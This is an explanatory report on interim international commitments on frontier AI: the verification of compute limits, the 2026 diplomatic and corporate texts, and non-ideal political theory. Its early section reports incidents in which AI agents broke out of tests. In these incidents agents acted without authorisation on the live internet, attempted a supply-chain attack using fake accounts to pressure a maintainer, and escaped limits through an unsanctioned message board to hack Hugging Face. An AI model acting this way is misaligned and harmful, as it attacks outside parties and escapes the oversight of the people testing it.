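# Interim international commitments on frontier AI

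## Why states consider commitments they cannot yet fully verify

An interim international commitment on frontier AI is a promise one state makes to others about the most capable AI systems, to apply until there is a lasting agreement whose parties can check each other's compliance. Some of these promises concern openness, such as reporting accidents or sharing test results, while others limit what developers may build. For now, other states can only partly verify whether a state is keeping either kind of promise.

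Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Because each year's leading model is soon ordinary, rules often use a steadier measure, training compute, which is the total amount of calculation a developer spends on producing a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licence for any training above 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), which developers would get only after presenting plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that figure, but ten thousand of them working without interruption would need less than twelve days. Training on this scale takes buildings full of specialised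 chips and a large supply of electricity, which is one reason people who work on verification tend to begin with the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) defines verification as any process that lets the parties to an agreement assess whether the others are complying. In a verifiable regime, the parties can do this with enough confidence and early enough to respond to a breach. An interim commitment covers the time until such a regime exists.

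Proposals for the lasting regime vary widely in ambition. The most modest is a body that writes common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and leaves each state to apply them at home. An inspectorate would go further by placing its own staff or instruments inside data centres, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. The most demanding is a treaty that caps development, for instance by forbidding any training run above an agreed number of FLOP. Harack and colleagues also consider agreements to transfer knowledge or chips between states, pool resources in a joint project, or prepare together for emergencies. Incident reporting would be a useful interim step towards any of these, but a halt to development is harder to justify without some idea of what comes after it.

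### How the question reached governments in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of tests and acted against real organisations. One case happened at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. Its staff had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. On 28 July they noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems. In 10 of the runs, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

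In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. According to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters on purpose, so the rate of about one run in twelve does not predict the rate in ordinary use. The institute still treated the episode as partly a failure of alignment, by which it means whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. If that is right, tighter test environments would solve only part of the problem.

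The other July case had more political effect in Britain. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about the case. She asked in the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

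The government's own AI Security Institute (2026) then warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter on 29 November, which his office published the next day. Burnham read two passages aloud to a committee of MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement. The institute wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models, that there is evidence of this speeding up development, and that how far it will go is highly uncertain. In the other, the institute's directors said they believed, again with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

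The institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that the agents already in use will always behave as intended.

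In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded with a plan for an international compact during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. Britain can convene the negotiation, but most of the AI development that would need to be restrained happens in other countries. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) therefore makes American and Chinese participation a condition of success.

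### Why restraint depends on checking

A state that stops its developers from training models above some threshold while its rivals continue may lose ground economically and militarily. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the state would gain little safety from some dangers. A system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that escapes its makers' control, can do damage across borders wherever it is built.

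Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in the United States and China who appear to have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. One senior American legislator worried about "ceding ground to China." In the Chinese discussion, failure to develop was described as the greatest threat to security.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. They have an interest in saying this, since it excuses their companies from slowing down alone. But they also asked for American support for an international effort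 to build tools that could slow their own work, which would be an odd request if the pressure were only an excuse.

A state that would accept limits if its rivals did the same needs to know whether they are complying. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has reason to defect. They argue that verification can make a deal workable, and cite the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of arms control that Washington and Moscow could realistically consider and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. If the parallel holds, verification methods have to be developed before the agreement, or at least alongside it.

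Most methods for verifying AI commitments have not been built yet. States can observe from outside where a rival builds data centres and how much power it supplies to them. They cannot reliably see what the chips inside are computing, and the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. To prove it is following a rule about computation, a state would have to open its data centres to some form of inspection, which could expose commercial and military secrets they may hold.

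### How long the means of checking would take to build

Harack and colleagues give the most specific published estimate. They judged a range of possible agreements as if states put them into effect today, and again as if five years of serious effort had first gone into verification.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
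| Share specialised AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The row on data centres matters most here, because a pause or a cap on training is a rule about computations in data centres. Harack and colleagues elsewhere put the time needed to prepare verification for such rules at "a few years". One scheme they describe would require designing, building and installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It would also need a separate data centre that all sides have examined and trust, where they could run checks without exposing one another's secrets.

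The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do, and that the rules may have to cover even secret uses by armies and intelligence agencies. If any of these proves too pessimistic, the task gets easier. However, the estimate is generous in counting the years from the start of a serious effort, because each year that states put off the work delays a verifiable regime by a year. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to pace development across the frontier.

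Baker and colleagues do not say when full verification will be possible, but they describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale computation, some of which could be used sooner than others. Three depend on technology inside the chips or attached to them, which a determined state could probably evade until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start on these with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, since a cheating government might need only a few loyal accomplices. A state that accepts an interim commitment today would therefore have some evidence about the others' conduct, though of uncertain strength.

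Even perfect verification would also not show whether the rules being verified serve their purpose. Inspectors could confirm that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations, and the model could still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that serve a policy aim as a separate, unsolved problem.

### How the wait compares with forecasts of AI progress

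A serious effort that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029 if it took three years, or at the end of 2031 if it took five. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly AI advances, which nobody can yet predict with confidence.

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it adds that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict. One signatory wrote in a personal comment that frontier labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If, for illustration, such AI arrived in 2030, a five-year verification programme would finish too late, and a three-year one only just in time. If it arrived in 2040, the five-year programme would finish eight years early. A government that thinks the later date is more likely still has to allow for the earlier one, because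 it cannot make up the lost years if it guesses wrong.

Attempts to measure how far AI is speeding up AI research are contested. Anthropic commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to estimate the effect on the company's own research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a sceptical account of the result. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. These are reasons to treat the estimates with caution. The redaction also illustrates the verification problem on a small scale, because outsiders could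 not examine the key evidence even though the company had invited the evaluator in.

Anthropic warns in its share-offering filing, quoted in *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that it "may imminently meet" its internal definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This warning is hard to weigh because companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the prospect of fast progress may also attract buyers. Acceleration is also a lower bar than recursive self-improvement. According to an OpenAI employee in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), AI systems at the company already do much of the work of training experimental models, but humans still direct the experiments.

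Better evidence may not come in time to settle the matter. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute telling Burnham that clear signs of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If the institute is right, a government that waits for those signs before it starts building ways to verify commitments will not have them ready until several years after the signs appear.

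## What states had promised by December 2026

A government that proposes a new commitment on frontier AI needs to know what others have already accepted, or it may spend a year negotiating for what it could have had by signing an existing text. In seven weeks of autumn 2026, governments and companies issued four such texts, and Britain then proposed a fifth. The states' promises in them are political commitments, which are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. The promises use verbs that differ a good deal in strength. A leader who "commits" to testing can later be asked whether it happened, whereas one who "calls for" testing is usually asking somebody else to do it.

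| Text (2026) | Who joined | Operative words | Force | Could outsiders tell if someone broke it? | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 states and the European Commission | "call for" | Political | Hardly, since it consists of requests without dates | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25–26 September | United States, China | "established"; "agreed to establish" | Political | A missed meeting might show; an unreported incident might not | All other states, since it is bilateral |
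| White House accord, 29 September | Six American companies, with President Trump | A "joint commitment" by the companies | "Morally binding", in Trump's words | They could see whether a company hires an auditor, but not what the auditor finds | Microsoft; all non-American developers |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups | "commit"; "agree to publish" | Political | In part, since missing publications would show | United States, China, Britain; Google, Meta, xAI |
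| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Nobody yet | "calling for" | A proposal | There is nothing to break yet | Not applicable |

### What the earlier summits left behind

Governments made their first joint promises about frontier AI at a series of summits. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to work together to identify the risks. The declaration gave no state a specific task, so it would be hard to show that any had broken it.

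The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a more definite commitment, though from companies rather than states. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish outlines of how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that in extreme cases the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This conditional limit on development is stricter than anything in the state texts of autumn 2026 described below. However, each company was to decide for itself which risks were intolerable and whether it had reduced them enough.

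At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the host government emphasized spreading the benefits of AI. The United States, China and many other countries endorsed the closing declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about access and cooperation. It added little to the Bletchley Declaration on restraining frontier development.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's week of speeches by world leaders, a group of governments led by Norway and Finland published a joint statement on frontier models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories. They represent 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister signed separately and another signatory is the president of the European Commission. Press and campaign accounts give 21 or 22 countries, probably because they counted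 signatures. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and the statement remains open to others.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Most signatories have few or no frontier developers of their own. They can still set conditions for models sold in their markets, a considerable power for the European Union, but they cannot slow work in California or Beijing by agreeing among themselves.

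The signatories make three requests, each to a different audience. They ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make testing mandatory for all companies, and the signatories do not commit to passing such a law. Their second request asks governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. This comes closest to a promise, because the signatories lead the governments that would have to carry it out, but it sets no deadline and does not define "serious".

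Finally, they ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Since this asks them only to explore the idea, a government could comply by holding a seminar. States might be more willing to commit in advance to meeting at a set level of capability because they would not yet have to agree on what to do at the meeting. The signatories do not suggest what the thresholds should be.

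The statement also calls for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, so that poorer countries do not lose out. The consultations before a UN dialogue on AI governance in the summer of 2026 suggest why. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, they drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A proposal that offers only restraint would therefore probably attract fewer states than one that also offers expertise or access.

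### The positions taken at the United Nations

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the rest of that week. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter rules, so the selection of speeches may favour speakers who share its concerns. On the day the Call appeared, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". On 22 September the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

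Guterres's phrase "responsible pacing" refers to the speed of development, which the Call does not directly address. But a secretary-general cannot commit member states, and the phrase could mean anything from a temporary halt to a little more testing between releases.

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council, at a meeting that put no obligation on anyone. Aguirre reports that they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, matching what the Call's signatories had asked for two days earlier. These requests were more modest than the slower pace of development that some company leaders, especially Amodei, had been calling for.

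China and Trump differ on where states should negotiate. On 28 September China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the country valued the UN's central role and wanted a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through their intergovernmental dialogue. The United States had sent a White House adviser to the UN's summer dialogue, which Brookings describes as working-level participation. So a UN body would suit Beijing better than Washington. By the end of September, their new bilateral dialogue was the only forum both had endorsed.

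### One understanding in two wordings

The American and Chinese governments reached that forum through trade talks. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's report on the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

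President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
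| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. Trump uses the two terms to mean the same thing, so the difference may be only stylistic. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and an official who read the American text that way could conclude that the channel does not yet apply to anything. A one-sentence definition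 would prevent this, but neither government supplied one.

The two texts also don't define an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to go through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. During the break-ins of July 2026, for example, agents from OpenAI, an American company, hacked Hugging Face, and there was no Chinese victim. Under the September wording, officials could reasonably disagree about whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing or treat it as a domestic matter. As long as both readings are possible, neither side can accuse the other of breaking the promise by staying silent.

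The American wording also said "by November" where the Chinese said "in November", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version. Governments that mean to hold each other to a date usually agree on a single text, so the two versions suggest that the understanding was a statement of intent.

Even so, analysts quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) considered the summit's small steps important because working groups might stop disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. A channel for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power company in the other, a quick message that nobody had ordered the attack might prevent retaliation. Such a channel would be a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the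 risk of misreading a rival without limiting what the rival may do.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The article also notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

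Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI are hard to reconcile.

The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, though it does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This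 would be broader than the understanding that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, so a government should not rely on this report without confirmation from either capital.

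It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Xinhua does not mention a session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the channel. Perhaps the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange, since neither wording specifies who has to attend. In that case both governments met their deadline, but made little visible progress on the technical matters Bessent had listed. If they had planned a separate meeting of officials, they may have missed the only date in the understanding within two months of setting it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, even though a meeting is one of the easiest promises to check.

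Relations between the United States and China are warmer but more fragile than these details suggest. The Shenzhen meeting was the presidents' third of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But the meeting followed new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, so it benefits from senior officials who already meet regularly, but it could suffer if those talks break down for reasons unrelated to AI.

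### The White House accord

Four days after the fact sheet on China, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies are to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. Each company will hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports.

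Companies made this promise to a president, so other states have no claim under it. It still affects those states, because most of the developers whose behaviour worries them are on the list.

The accord has no announced enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, and that the accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Duball presents it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose.

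A moral commitment depends heavily on the people who made it. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had resigned as its chief executive by the time of the Shenzhen summit. Nvidia may well honour the commitment, but if it did not, nobody outside the company would have an obvious way to enforce it.

External audit is the most promising part of the accord, since an auditor could find problems that a company would rather not look for. Under the accord, the audit reports go to a committee of the company's board, so a foreign government or an American voter could learn that an audit took place without learning that it found problems. Publishing even a summary of each audit would make the promise much easier to check.

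The same difficulty affects two earlier American arrangements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. The administration decided not to publish it, so the public cannot see which models it covers or what thresholds apply, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. The United States may in practice be examining its companies' models more closely than many signatories of the Call examine theirs. But a rival government that has not read the rules cannot be reassured by them or offer to match them.

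### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with companies and civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, including AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero.

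Five of the declaration's six states had already signed the Call for Control, and France was the only newcomer. The other 15 of the Call's 20 states, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, had not yet signed the declaration, which uses "commit" where the Call uses "call for". The declaration remains open, so some of them may still sign. If they do not, the comparison would suggest that firmer wording loses a text most of its supporters, though some governments may simply not have been present.

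The signatories commit to a common framework, built on existing ones, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control of autonomous or misaligned models. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. Of the promises in that autumn's texts, this is the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the repository is still empty in a year.

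The lack of a date weakens the publication promise, as does the word "non-sensitive", which lets each signatory decide what to withhold. A company could publish its reassuring results and classify the alarming ones as sensitive. It might have good reason to, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. Signatories could address this problem by disclosing that they had withheld a finding and what category of risk it concerned, without giving the details.

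They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. The strength of this commitment depends on what each country's authorities require. It mostly repeats the law where standards are demanding, and there would be nothing to comply with if a state had no standards.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in both Washington and Paris. The other four signatories of the White House accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, are not on the Paris list, and Microsoft signed only in Paris. A government that wants all the leading American developers under one set of promises would have to persuade some of them to sign something new, or ask the American government to persuade them.

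### The proposed Manchester Compact

Three weeks after Paris, British Prime Minister Burnham proposed the compact introduced in the previous section. He wants agreement on four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office says that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

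The first three largely repeat the Call for Control, which Britain had not signed in September. The compact could add participants, since the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, all of which stayed out of the Call. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States had already secured a G20 agreement on light-touch AI regulation, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm's briefing from early September. Britain would be asking the same group to move some way in the other direction.

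The guardrails also only partly address the danger that Burnham stresses, recursive self-improvement. They would help people notice that it was happening, and the first implies that someone could intervene, but they do not rule it out or say at what point a developer should stop. Perhaps Burnham left out such limits to keep Washington and Beijing involved. More detail should come from the proposed international standards that the AI Security Institute is to publish before the Miami meeting.

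Burnham plans to conclude the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, although Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable could shift dramatically. A year is a normal time to negotiate such a document, but the forecasts in the previous section suggest that it is a long time in AI development.

### Which promises are common and which are missing

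Testing appears in nearly all of these texts. The Call's signatories ask for it, the Paris signatories commit to a common framework for it, the White House accord relies on audits, and Bessent expected to discuss it with China. Incident reporting is almost as common, and both leading AI powers support it in the US-China channel. Governments have also been quick to promise dialogue. These commitments are probably popular because a state can keep all of them and still build the most capable model in the world as fast as it can.

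Neither the United States nor China has promised to limit AI development, whether through a cap on training compute, a pause, or a ban on any method of building AI. The closest they have come is the principle of human control, which Xi endorsed in Shenzhen and which Bessent says both presidents accept for military decisions. The principle currently restrains very little. A developer whose models write and train their successors could claim to respect it as long as an employee approves each release, and no government has said what would count as losing control.

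Campaigners have asked for more than states have promised. The Future of Life Institute's response to the UN speeches included a demand that every country stop developing the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement. Guterres's "responsible pacing" also implies restraint, and the Seoul companies accepted a version of the idea in 2024 when they agreed that some risks would be a reason not to build a model.

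A government drafting a new commitment at the end of 2026 could usefully make an existing promise more precise, for example by agreeing with the United States and China on which incidents should be reported through their channel, who must receive the alert, and within how many hours. Or it could seek the first limit on development that a major AI power would accept, which would be more valuable but far harder to get. Another general call for testing would repeat what twenty states and the European Commission signed in September.

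## Justifying an interim commitment under non-ideal conditions

A government choosing between a modest reporting promise and a limit on development, or deciding whether to hold out for something better, needs a way to judge steps that everyone knows fall short of the best arrangement. Non-ideal theory is the branch of political philosophy that deals with this problem. Most work in this field is about unjust societies rather than a dangerous technology, so applying its arguments to frontier AI means extending them beyond their original subject.

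### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished ideal from non-ideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society, assuming that everyone complies with the principles of justice and that the society is developed enough to put them into practice. Non-ideal theory applies when either assumption fails. Both fail for frontier AI, because some states may break their promises and the institutions that could catch them do not exist yet.

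In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), a book about international relations, Rawls wrote that non-ideal theory looks for ways to reach a long-term goal, "usually in gradual steps". The policies used to get there must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. In *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (2010), Hendrix lists a further standard that the philosopher A. John Simmons draws from Rawls, which is to reduce more grievous injustices before less grievous ones. A foreign ministry with one small AI team might therefore work on loss of control before the labelling of synthetic images, if it thinks loss of control is the graver danger.

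In a passage that Hendrix quotes, Simmons points out that these judgments need different kinds of expertise. Moral permissibility is a matter for philosophers, while possibility and effectiveness are matters for political scientists, economists and psychologists. With an AI pause, for example, a diplomat may know whether China would sign, and an engineer may know whether a cap on training compute would slow anything down. Neither has special authority on whether it is fair for a pause to make patients wait longer for a medicine. Since a popular and workable policy can still wrong somebody, an official should get a separate answer on each condition.

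Political possibility is the condition most open to abuse, because a government can claim that anything it would rather not do is impossible. Valentini's *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012) gives the example of a society where justice requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income, but a reformer who allows for their selfishness asks for 1%. The smaller request may raise more money, but it hides how far the wealthy fall short of what they owe. Similarly, a government that asks Washington and Beijing only for talks, because they will accept nothing more, should keep a record of what it thinks they ought to do. Otherwise people may come to think that talks are all the two governments owe.

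Some writers doubt that agreements on AI are possible at this stage. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, is sceptical of treaties, institutions and conditional commitments that states would have to create before powerful AI exists, and mentions the Washington Naval Treaty, which halted an arms race that had already begun. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, treat AI company leaders' own warnings as grounds for urgent international legal work. Leicht's objection had weakened somewhat by the end of 2026, because AI agents were already in wide use and several had attacked real organisations. But the attacks had led to calls for testing and reporting, not to any limit on development.

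### Whether a step needs a destination

Simmons, in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), reads Rawls's conditions strictly. On this reading, a policy must be possible and effective as part of a strategy for ending all injustices, so reducing one injustice is not enough. Simmons allows that a reformer may sometimes choose the morally worse policy in the short term, if the better-looking one would permanently block progress toward that goal.

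Suppose a government could choose either a voluntary accord under which AI companies audit themselves or a small pilot in which foreign inspectors visit a single data centre. The accord might prevent more accidents this year. But Simmons's reading favours the pilot if a lasting regime will need inspectors and companies would later cite the accord as a reason to keep inspectors out.

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that reformers do not need a final goal. He wrote that people can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing the height of Everest, and that they can tell a society without racial discrimination is more just than an otherwise identical society with it, without describing a perfectly just one. Valentini recounts that Simmons had answered an earlier version of this argument. Simmons argued that the relative height of two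 lesser peaks matters conclusively only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest peak, and nobody can know that without knowing which peak is highest.

The dispute matters in practice for AI because proposals for the lasting regime range from a standards body to a cap on development. If Simmons is right, a government can't fully justify any step until it has settled which of these it is working towards, and by then the step may be too late. Under Sen's approach, the government can act now, but it risks ending up with a regime it didn't want.

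Hendrix takes a position between them. Reformers may need some implicit idea of the goal, but they need not work it out before they act, and may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to reduce. An official can apply this by checking whether a proposed step is compatible with each of the lasting regimes that have serious support. Incident reporting is compatible with all of them. A rule that only national agencies may examine models would suit a standards body but obstruct an international inspectorate, so a government that might want an inspectorate later should avoid agreeing to the rule now.

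Recent academic work applies this debate to AI companies and domestic policy more than to promises between states. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that developers already work in Sen's manner. When they train a model to behave well, they compare outputs, reduce particular harms and patch their policies as problems appear, without starting from a complete account of justice. The comparison with diplomacy is limited because a company can retrain a model within months, whereas states may take years to renegotiate an agreement, so choosing the wrong long-term goal does more harm to a government than to a company.

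Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds a related mistake in various proposals for regulating AI. Their supporters compare an existing arrangement with an ideal one and call it inefficient because it falls short. Zhang borrows this criticism from the economist Harold Demsetz and applies it to human oversight. Showing that AI is not fully reliable is not enough to justify putting people in charge of it, because one would also need to know how reliable the people are. The criticism applies to both sides of the argument about interim commitments. Critics cannot dismiss a reporting pledge by showing that a treaty with inspectors would be better, if no such treaty is on offer. Supporters of a pause cannot just list the dangers of a race, but have to compare the race with the pause that states would actually keep.

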